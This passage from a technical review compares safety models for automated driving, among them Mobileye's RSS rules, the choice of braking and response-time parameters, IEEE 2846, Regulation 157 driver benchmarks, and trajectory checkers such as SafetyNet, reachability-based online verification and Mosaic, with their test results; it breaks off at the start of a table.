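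The hardest case is a child behind a row of parked cars. By Mobileye's calculation, the camera may first see the child from 0.3 metres away, and a car could stop in that distance only if it were driving at less than 1 m/s. Mobileye's two documents avoid requiring such a low speed in different ways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out. Under *Implementing the RSS Model*, the car is responsible unless it brakes after the child comes into view and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. A child who runs one metre at 10 km/h is in front of the car within 0.4 seconds, before the brakes take effect, so the car must already have been driving at less than 10 km/h. A car that passes the parked cars at 30 km/h and hits the child could therefore be blameless under the first document but responsible under the second.

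### Why evasive action is the hardest rule to specify

The fifth rule applies when another driver has failed to respond properly and the usual response is not enough. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* gives the example of a front car that swerves and exposes an object in the road. The car behind cannot stop in time, but it must swerve too if the next lane is free.

In the formal version, the car predicts that the offending driver will keep the current acceleration or, if braking, will brake to a standstill and stay there. An evasive manoeuvre is a planned movement that begins within the usual RSS limits, avoids a collision under this prediction, and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must perform one.

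The distance rules need only current positions and speeds and some limits on what others may do, while the fifth rule also needs a prediction about a driver who is already breaking those limits. If that driver notices the danger and swerves the same way, the escape may lead to a crash. The rule also applies whenever an escape exists, even if the car doesn't find it. A program that considers only braking may miss a swerve that would have worked, and proving that no escape exists would mean ruling out every possible movement.

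*RSS Explained* requires the car to act if it can avoid the crash "safely and legally". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave out "legally" in their version of the rule, and they use "legal" to describe a manoeuvre that stays within RSS limits. An engineer could therefore get different answers from the two texts about whether the car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash.

The proof that cars do not collide if they all respond properly does not depend on the fifth rule. A system that omits the rule keeps that guarantee but loses some protection against drivers who break the rules. Hasuo cites a proposal to make swerving part of the ordinary proper response as well, which would allow shorter following distances because the car would not have to rely on braking alone.

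### Proving that the car also arrives

Each driving situation needs its own safety condition, response and proof, and working these out by hand becomes impractical when several vehicles and manoeuvres are involved. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, developed a formal method for combining small rules into larger ones. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1960s to prove programs correct, with equations of motion. Its statements have the form

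{P} α {Q} : S

This means that if P is true when the car begins the manoeuvre α, then the manoeuvre ends, Q is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For an RSS rule, P is the condition on distances, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. Q is a goal, which the original RSS lacks.

Their main example is a car that has to cross two lanes and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder, as it might in an emergency. Ordinary RSS keeps the car from hitting anyone on the way, but the car could obey it and still drive past the stopping point, stuck in its original lane. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the method works backwards from the goal. It first finds the positions and speeds from which the car can stop at the right point on the shoulder. These become the goal of the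 last lane change, and the conditions for that change become the goal of the one before. The result is a condition that the car can check before it starts.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions.

The guarantee of reaching the shoulder assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, which rarely happens in real traffic. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* therefore adds ordinary RSS as a second fallback. If another vehicle changes speed, the car stops pursuing the goal of reaching the shoulder and only avoids collisions until conditions allow it to resume. The proof covers safety in both cases, provided that nobody hits the car from behind, but it covers arrival only when the other vehicles' speeds stay constant.

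Simulations with a research planner from Mazda produced no collisions, and the car reached the shoulder in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, the car was about to speed up and merge ahead of a vehicle in the next lane when the vehicle in front of the car braked for half a second. The car braked too, then merged as planned and stopped at the target. When the vehicle in front braked for two seconds and the target was closer, the car merged behind the vehicle in the next lane instead. These runs show that the car can recover from an interruption, but they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary traffic.

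Hasuo thinks a complete set of RSS rules is a long way off because there are so many driving situations. He argues that a partial set is still useful around a planner, because it protects the car in the situations it covers and the planner handles the rest as well as it can. A proved rule also stays proved, so the set can only grow.

### Obligations and their loopholes

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and left out distances. This logic separates what a car ought to do from what it can or will do, which let them test what follows from the rules themselves.

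Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that the right-of-way rule forbids drivers to take priority but does not require anyone to give it, so traffic stops if everyone waits. They therefore added a duty for the group as a whole to let somebody go first. They also had to correct their first version of the prohibition, which would have obliged a car skidding helplessly into a junction to make everyone else give way, something it cannot control. The corrected version only requires a car to make sure that it does not proceed without having been given priority. They did not attempt the rules on limited visibility and evasive action, which they called "too vague for formalization". This is a fair description of the one-line rules, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give longer definitions of both.

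Their main objection concerns the star-shape calculation, in which a car considers only crashes between itself and another vehicle. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason could make the driver behind it brake, causing a third driver to run into the second. In their logic, choosing not to refrain from contributing to a crash is the same as contributing to it, so they conclude that RSS permits this behaviour. Under RSS, the third driver would be responsible for following too closely. But careful human drivers try not to provoke other people's mistakes, and the pairwise rules do not require this.

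### What the open-source library enforces

Intel published an open C++ implementation of RSS, *ad-rss-lib*, that developers can connect to their own planners. They have to give it a description of the car's surroundings, and Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* helps them build that description from map data. In the CARLA simulator, according to its documentation, a component called RssSensor pairs the car with each nearby road user, checks whether each pair is safe, and combines the required responses. A second component, RssRestrictor, then limits the commands that reach the vehicle.

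In the merge with the van 20 metres behind, the planner might command the car to accelerate and steer left. RSS rules out the movement to the left but lets the car accelerate in its own lane. The planner still has to decide whether to speed up and look for a larger gap or slow down and merge behind the van. If it chooses badly, the car may comply with every RSS limit and still reach the end of the lane without merging.

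The library does not implement the fifth rule. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the library cannot tell whether an evasive manoeuvre would hit an obstacle or take the car off the road, so it never starts one. It only restricts movement in the dangerous direction. The planner may brake harder or change lanes faster than required, as long as it stays within the other limits. When another driver breaks the rules and ordinary braking is not enough, any evasive manoeuvre must therefore come from the unverified planner.

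Developers who use the library now have to maintain it themselves. Intel no longer accepts patches and recommends that users make their own copies, according to the project's main page, *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*. The software index PyPI (2025) lists the Python version's last release as July 2025.

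## Choosing the assumptions: how cautious the rules should be

The RSS proof holds for a wide range of response times, accelerations and braking rates, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the rules assume harder braking by the vehicle in front, fewer drivers will exceed the assumption, but the car has to keep a longer following distance. The car cannot look up the true value because it has no information about the front vehicle's brakes.

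In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a presentation for Intel and Mobileye, Weast calculates the braking rates of six vehicles from published stopping distances. The rates range from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six exceed the 8 m/s² assumed for the front car in the earlier example of two cars at 25 m/s. If the front car braked like the Porsche, the safe gap would grow from 58 metres to 72. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car that had to rule out every rear-end crash would always have to keep a following distance based on the best-braking vehicle on the market.

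### Suggested values and their effect on traffic

*Parameter Discussion*, from Intel's open-source RSS library, suggests a response time of one second for the automated car and two for everyone else, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking between 4 and 8 m/s². The braking rates are a rule of thumb from German driving schools. With these values, an automated car following another needs a gap of 89 metres, or about 3.6 seconds, when both are travelling at 25 m/s.

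RSS requires a gap of 41 metres at 50 km/h. The German convention is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 25 metres at that speed, so a driver who followed it exactly would constantly violate RSS. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the rear car might be accelerating hard when the front car brakes. Intel considers an alternative assumption, that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit. For a car already travelling at the limit, this would cut the gap to 26 metres, one metre more than the German convention.

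Intel decided against reducing the required distance further for cars with no planned acceleration. A car can speed up unintentionally on a slope, and if the formulas became law, the required distance would apply regardless of planned acceleration.

Intel chose its suggested sideways values so that two cars can pass each other in neighbouring lanes without a conflict, even with a response time of two seconds. It assumes a lane three metres wide and a car two metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. With sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and braking of 0.8 m/s², a car uses exactly that half metre. The values therefore do not describe how hard drivers can swerve.

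### Fitting the values to recorded driving

Researchers have also tried to derive the values from real traffic. Elli (2021), of Intel, fitted them by optimisation to recordings of ordinary driving in the United States, so the result did not depend on rare near-crashes. Elli then reduced the response time from 1.92 seconds to 0.5, the value assumed for an automated car. In the earlier example, that change alone halves the gap, from 117 metres to 58. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) applied a similar optimisation to driving in Los Angeles.

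Other calibrations focused on dangerous moments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) took 200 cut-ins from recordings in Shanghai, all with a time to collision below three seconds, and replayed them in a simulator with RSS. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) used 6,146 car-following episodes from the same Shanghai study, 223 of them safety-critical. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) studied the same traffic, called the original distance too conservative and tested a shorter one.

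Assumptions fitted to ordinary driving can be badly wrong. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) analysed nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. They took the most extreme value recorded for each type of road user as the limit of foreseeable behaviour. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². The recordings contain no emergency stop, which is the event that the front car's assumed maximum braking is meant to cover. If an engineer used 2.01 m/s² in the first RSS example and left the other values unchanged, the formula would give a safe gap of zero at 50 km/h. That value would also break the condition that the rear car's guaranteed braking must be weaker than the front car's assumed maximum.

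A different problem with copying the distances people keep is that people break their own traffic rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with the safe distance in German traffic law, which is not the RSS distance, and found that drivers violated the legal rule by about 10% on average.

### Slopes, tyres and ice

Koopman and colleagues point out that even a well-chosen braking rate won't hold everywhere, because braking depends on the grip between tyre and road where the car brakes. On a downhill slope, gravity also works against the brakes. A 10% slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which lengthens the gap in the 25 m/s example from 58 metres to 81. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. On a snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one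 side, brakes on ice.

The driver in front may also have fitted better brakes or tyres. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some can. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s with different combinations of braking ability and a response time of half a second. Some of their results are below, with gaps in metres and braking as a fraction of g.

| Rear car's braking | Front car 0.5–0.6 g | Front car 0.7–1.0 g | Front car above 1 g |
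|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 674 | 695 | 727 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 79 | 100 | 132 |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 19 | 41 | 72 |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay more than 700 metres behind the car in front on a dry summer road. In some situations, no following distance is enough. In one example, the front car slides down an icy valley, up the other side and then backwards into the car following it.

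Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the safe distance for the worst values within each region, and can test those values physically. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and uses that region's distance. It can also use hints, such as switching to an icy region before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, or slowing right down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow. A manufacturer could start with a slow, cautious car and add less restrictive regions later.

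This keeps probabilities out of the distance formula but moves the uncertainty to the choice of region. If a car mistakes an icy bridge for a dry road, its safety proof is valid only under assumptions that don't hold on the bridge. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty remains, and leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work. The regions also help only if the car can tell them apart, which might require it to test its brakes from time to time.

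### Letting the distance depend on uncertainty

Other researchers do include uncertainty when they calculate the safe distance. Hasuo mentions PURSS, which extends RSS to uncertain perception, and two variants that account for risk, RSS+ and the Risk-Aware Safety Layer.

In the earlier example, suppose the sensors measure the front car's speed to within 1 m/s and the gap to within two metres. The car behind can plan for the worst case, a front car at 24 m/s and a gap two metres shorter than measured. It then needs a measured gap of 63 metres instead of 58. If heavy rain increases the errors to 3 m/s and five metres, it needs 72 metres. The margin then grows automatically when the sensors are less accurate, whereas a fixed margin would be too long in good weather or too short in bad.

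Sensor errors have no firm upper limit, so an engineer has to decide how unlikely an error must be before the car may ignore it. A rule based on risk, which combines the probability of a crash with its severity, also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Koopman and colleagues reject feeding probability distributions through the RSS formulas because RSS could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. The concern is fair, but their own scheme also loses some of that benefit when the car chooses a region.

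### A standard that lists assumptions without numbers

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued standard 2846 in April 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving must consider, whether or not the model is RSS. Certad and colleagues describe these as limits on speed, acceleration, braking, direction of travel and wandering within a lane. Which limits apply depends on the situation:

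- For a car behind another vehicle, the only one is how hard the vehicle in front may brake.
- For a car with a vehicle behind it as well, the follower's maximum acceleration and minimum braking also matter.
- For a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing, there are nine, including how quickly the pedestrian may change direction.

The standard gives no values for these limits, so two companies can both follow it and assume very different braking by the car in front. The right values vary with the place and the situation, as Weast's presentation stresses, and a number that suits a motorway would not suit a residential street. A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, explains how to choose values based on the type of scenario, the road and the objects nearby. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, says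 that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The latest revision, 2846a, covers more scenarios and types of road user. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was already on sale and the formal version was due that summer. The group's eight voting members then included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Intel or Mobileye. Regulators attended only occasionally, as observers.

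### Models that start from other assumptions

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, which the company tested in simulation, also starts from what each road user could do to avoid a crash. Each road user has a safety procedure, typically braking to a stop, and claims the space it would pass through during that procedure. When two claims overlap, both road users must act to reduce the overlap. The size of a claim depends on the assumed braking and reaction time, so the model relies on the same kind of assumptions as RSS.

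United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, uses models differently, with simulated drivers as a benchmark. If the simulated driver could have prevented a crash, the automated car must prevent it too, but it does not have to drive like the model. The regulation was the first global one for approving automated driving systems, and originally covered cars that keep to their lane on a motorway at up to 60 km/h.

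Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared four such models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The first is a formula in the regulation for cut-ins by slower vehicles. It requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

v/12 + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must cope with a vehicle that enters its lane 12 metres ahead.

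The second model is the "competent and careful" human driver. This driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. After a delay of just over a second, the driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

The third was RSS, with response time and braking values that give a gap of 29 metres at 25 m/s, a third of the gap under Intel's suggestions. The fourth, the fuzzy safety model, was their own. It calculates two distances much like the RSS distance, one for comfortable braking and one for hard braking. When the gap is between the two, it brakes in proportion to the danger. With both cars at 25 m/s, it begins to slow gently when the gap falls below about 82 metres, and at 55 metres it brakes at about 1.5 m/s². RSS has no middle range and classes every situation as either safe or dangerous.

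In simulated cut-ins, RSS and the fuzzy model avoided some crashes that the regulation's formula and the careful driver model did not, mainly when the other vehicle started far ahead and moved across slowly. In those cases, the formula and the careful driver model reacted only once there was an emergency, which was too late. RSS also caused some crashes when a much slower vehicle drifted across from a short distance ahead. The car would have passed it in time at a constant speed, but RSS made the car brake and the two collided.

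Mattas and colleagues then tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways. For the 99 most severe cut-ins, none of which ended in a crash, they counted how often each model classified a crash as unavoidable. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where any braking for the other vehicle was a false alarm.

| Model | Cut-ins wrongly judged unavoidable (of 99) | False alarms (of 243,897) |
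|---|---|---|
| Formula in Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| Careful human driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the first two models classified as unavoidable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had anticipated the cut-ins and slowed early, as Liu and colleagues also observed in Shanghai. The fuzzy model raised twenty times as many false alarms as RSS. However, it usually braked gently, while RSS braked hard. Braking hard for a vehicle that stays in its lane would surprise the traffic behind.

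The comparison somewhat favours the fuzzy model, since its inventors chose the tests and did not calibrate the parameters of either model. The recordings also contain no crashes, so they cannot show whether a model sets too high a standard for drivers. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the careful driver and the fuzzy model on 38 more dangerous cut-ins, recorded in the United States, in which the driver had only just avoided a crash. They removed the driver's evasive braking from each recording and let the model take over.

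The careful-driver model braked half a second later than the real driver in the median case and crashed three times. All three crashes involved vehicles that moved across quickly. The model ignores that speed because it considers only the vehicles' position. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Two-thirds of the real drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that they were more careful than average, so a model of a careful driver should at least match them.

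A dangerous system can be approved if the benchmark brakes too late, but if it brakes too early, approval may require a car to avoid crashes that no careful human could.

### Who should set the numbers

Intel, like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, leaves the values in RSS open for discussion and regulation. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents the model as a starting point for a debate between industry, regulators and the public. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) points out that the draft European rules referred to "harsh braking" without defining it, so each manufacturer could have assumed a different value. It recommends defined limits that manufacturers could enter directly into formulas like those of RSS, and warns against basing them on the worst conceivable case, a racing car that brakes at 4 g.

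IEEE leaves the values to whoever applies the standard and gives guidance on how to justify them. This allows for local conditions, but it lets a company choose values in which it has an interest. Under RSS, assuming a lower maximum for the front car's braking shortens the following distance and makes the automated car more agile. It also shifts the blame for some crashes to the driver in front. If the assumed maximum is 8 m/s², that could be the driver of a 1996 Civic who brakes harder than that in an emergency stop for a child. A company should not be able to make that decision for other road users by changing its own software, so this value at least needs public approval. The case for public approval is weaker for the automated car's own response time and brakes, which the manufacturer knows best and can test.

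Regulation 157 sets numbers for the benchmark, not for the car's own rules. Mattas and colleagues prefer this arrangement because rules about how a car must operate can force every manufacturer into the same poor design. Under a benchmark, a company with faster sensors can use them to drive closer or more smoothly, as long as its car avoids every crash that the benchmark avoids. But Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the careful driver's parameter values. The fuzzy model's values have already changed. Mattas and colleagues assumed comfortable braking of 3 m/s², while *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the regulation's value as 4 m/s². The EU-funded i4Driving project has developed a library of human driver models as a baseline for assessing automated cars, according to CORDIS's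 *A model library of driving behaviours*.

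## Rule-based checkers that test and replace a planner's trajectory

RSS limits how a car may accelerate or steer at a given moment. A trajectory checker examines the planner's whole trajectory for the next few seconds, so it can also catch one that runs a red light or leaves the road. Its tests may include checking RSS safe distances. If the trajectory fails any test, the car follows a replacement.

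Checkers differ mainly in what they assume about other road users. The simplest assume that each one will follow a single predicted path, and the strictest allow for every path that traffic law permits.

### SafetyNet in San Francisco

Vitelli and colleagues, at Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet, built SafetyNet by adding a checker to the imitation planner that they had trained on 300 hours of human driving. The planner's trajectory is a series of states at equal time intervals. Each state gives the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, curvature and jerk. The checker applies three groups of tests:

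- The car must be able to drive the trajectory. The limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering changes come from tests with a real vehicle, and the team tightened several of them for comfort.
- The trajectory must not run a stop sign or a red light, violate another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- The car must not hit anyone. A separate program predicts where the other road users will be, and the checker looks for overlaps between their positions and the car's own. It also rejects trajectories that leave too little distance or time to the vehicle in front.

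If the trajectory fails any test, a conventional program generates candidates that run along the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle in front, and some make an emergency stop. The checker tests these too, and picks the one closest to what the planner wanted:

τ = argminᵢ ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖

τ̄ is the rejected trajectory, the τᵢ are the candidates that passed the check, and the vertical bars denote the distance between two trajectories. If the rejected trajectory merges in front of the van, the closest candidate that passed probably keeps the car in its own lane at its present speed. Near the end of the lane, only slower candidates pass the check, so the car brakes.

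The team tested SafetyNet in closed-loop simulation on 80 hours of driving that was not used to train the planner. The other vehicles kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid the simulated car. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with checker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
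| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

Passing within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the road edge counts as a collision. A close call means coming within 25 centimetres of someone, or being less than 1.5 seconds from a collision or less than one second behind the vehicle in front. The car is driving passively when it is more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human driver and behind that driver's position. Vitelli and colleagues accept the increase in passive driving as necessary for reducing collisions.

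The drop in uncomfortable braking is more surprising, since interrupting the planner might be expected to cause more of it. A likely reason is that the planner often produced jerky trajectories, which the comfort limits filtered out.

The team also reviewed the planner's failures by hand. The planner cut corners too closely and planned paths around buses as if they were car-sized. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles, which the team traced to artificial shifts of the car's position in the training data. These are regular faults with identifiable causes, and a simple geometric test catches most of them. More training data reduced collisions only slowly, but with the checker on, they were close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data.

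SafetyNet then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. These drives show that the system can handle real city traffic, but they are too short to confirm the simulated collision rate, because a car that averages 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles has an even chance of covering 150 miles without one.

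### What SafetyNet guarantees

Vitelli and colleagues describe SafetyNet as offering "safety and legality guarantees", yet it had one collision every 217 miles in simulation. The guarantee means only that each trajectory the car accepts has passed the listed tests, given the objects, map and predictions the checker received. A collision can still happen if another driver departs from the prediction, or if no test covers the danger.

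Both happened in the failure the team describes. The planner had brought the car close to the center line, which none of the tests forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state a command would lead to. SafetyNet checks only whether the proposed trajectory itself looks safe, so a series of accepted plans can lead the car into a state from which it has no safe trajectory.

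### Allowing for every lawful movement

Reachability analysis closes this gap. It replaces the single predicted path with the set of all positions that a road user could occupy at each moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the idea in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. A plan is safe up to time T if

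E(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for all t from 0 to T

E(t) is the area the car might cover at time t, allowing for imperfect steering and sensor noise. O(t) is the area anyone else might cover. The condition means that these areas never overlap.

However, O(t) grows quickly. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s² and will not exceed 15 m/s. After one second it will have travelled between 7.5 and 12.5 metres. After five seconds it may have stopped after 10 metres or travelled 72.5, so the uncertain stretch has grown from 5 metres to more than 60. With several vehicles, these stretches soon cover the whole road, and no long plan can pass the check.

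In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use traffic law to shrink the areas that other road users could reach. They assume that others will not reverse along a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these assumptions, the program drops it for that road user alone. They also verify only the first part of the planner's trajectory and a short emergency manoeuvre that follows it, called a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking in the lane or swerving onto the hard shoulder.

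The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The car starts in a safe state, with a verified fail-safe trajectory in memory.
2. The planner proposes a new trajectory.
3. The safety layer calculates the areas that others could lawfully reach, and looks for a new fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the proposal.
4. If the first part of the proposal and the new fail-safe trajectory both avoid these areas, the car sets off on the proposal and stores the new fail-safe trajectory.
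5. If not, the car follows the stored one. This is still safe, because it already allowed for everything that the others could lawfully have done in the meantime.

By induction, the car always has a verified trajectory to fall back on. The argument resembles the RSS proof, with the stored trajectory in place of the proper response.

The fail-safe trajectory must also end somewhere safe, or it would only postpone the collision. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* requires it to end in an "invariably safe set" of states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. These states include standing still in a permitted place and following another vehicle at a safe distance. The fail-safe trajectory branches off at the last moment when the car can still reach this set.

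Intervening so late keeps interventions rare but makes them harsher. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the opposite choice, a gentler emergency manoeuvre. This takes longer, so the program has to predict further ahead, the predicted areas grow, and it rejects more plans. Emergency stops would be smoother for passengers, but the car would drive more hesitantly.

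None of this depends on how the planner works, so Pek and colleagues argue that only the safety layer needs certification. Their prototype modules consist of a few thousand lines of code. If the computer fails, the car can still follow the last fail-safe trajectory, stored in separate memory.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls its guarantee "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. This is stronger than SafetyNet's guarantee because it covers every movement the law allows other road users to make, not just the predicted one.

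### Test drives and Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at up to 15 m/s. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car in its lane. The safety layer let it continue for seven seconds, then braked and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder when a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian.

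The BMW stayed safe every time, but the vehicle that cut in and the foam pedestrian's movements existed only in the car's software. The experiments therefore tested the calculations and the car's ability to carry out the manoeuvres, but provided little evidence about perception.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) applied the method to busier scenes, using traffic recorded in the Munich area. One scene resembles the merge with the van. The car was due to change lanes in front of a vehicle approaching from behind, which could lawfully have accelerated and closed the gap. The safety layer could not yet guarantee that the lane change would succeed, so a checker that required a guarantee for the whole manoeuvre would have kept the car in its lane. The safety layer let the car begin because it had found a fail-safe trajectory back into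 the original lane. At the next check, 0.6 seconds later, the gap was still large enough and the car completed the change.

In another scene the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. Its fail-safe trajectories could end before or after the junction but never inside it. The car waited for a cyclist to pass and then turned ahead of the oncoming vehicles. Pek repeated this scene and one in which a pedestrian steps into the road, using three different planners. The car stayed safe with each planner, but the safety layer intervened much more often for one that ignored all other road users.

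Pek and Althoff also measured how often the safety layer would interrupt a normal driver. People drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic, and the researchers later checked the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed, and the researchers examined each failure.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
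|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the program | 33 | False alarm |
| Program failed to find an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

More than half of the 101 cases were false alarms. The figure rises to 72 if the cases with uncertain data are included, since the road may well have been clear in those too. Most of the false alarms could be fixed in practice, for example by adding the missing right-of-way rules. They were also short, and the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

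Althoff says in TUM's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the safety module does not reduce driving performance. Outside experts doubted this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a figure in which the car is on a fail-safe path more than half the time, and warned that it could become a nuisance or even a danger to others.

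The 1.64% comes from human drivers, who anticipate trouble and so give a checker little to reject, while McDermid's figure comes from a demonstration of the method in critical scenes. Neither is the rate for a learned planner in ordinary traffic. The closest available figure is SafetyNet's 7.9%, which comes from a different and less strict checker.

### Two planners and one verifier

Rejecting a trajectory is less disruptive if a second planner has a good alternative ready. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines a learned and a rule-based planner in this way.

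The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the middle of the lane and adjusts its speed with a standard car-following formula. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to create 15 candidate trajectories, simulates them and picks the best. The learned planner, FlowDrive*, generates trajectories with a neural network. The asterisk marks a version with added post-processing, so it is not purely learned.

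At every step, a shared verifier examines one proposal from each planner. It assumes that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction, and rejects a proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A formula then scores the proposals that remain:

score = collision × road × direction × progress × performance

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The first three fall when the trajectory hits something, leaves the road or goes against traffic, and the progress factor penalises standing still. Performance is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). The car follows the proposal with the higher score, or FlowDrive*'s if the scores are equal. If the verifier rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

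Le Large and colleagues kept the verifier simple for the benchmark. It doesn't check whether the car stays on the road, because staying on the road only affects the score. *Mosaic* builds on *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), whose verifier is stricter. Each planner must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its proposal, and the verifier tests the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case predictions.

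The team tested Mosaic on 1,118 nuPlan scenes, first with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements and then with vehicles that react to the car. They also used interPlan, whose 80 scenes are more unusual. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
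| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

On nuPlan, Mosaic is only slightly better than the best single planners. GIGAFlow, which learned entirely in simulation, scored 93.8 with reacting traffic. Mosaic's gain on interPlan is larger. In scenes with crashed cars in the road, each planner scored zero on its own while Mosaic scored 29.80, but there were only ten such scenes.

Le Large and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. These results are for nuPlan with reacting traffic.

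| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a score of zero | Average score |
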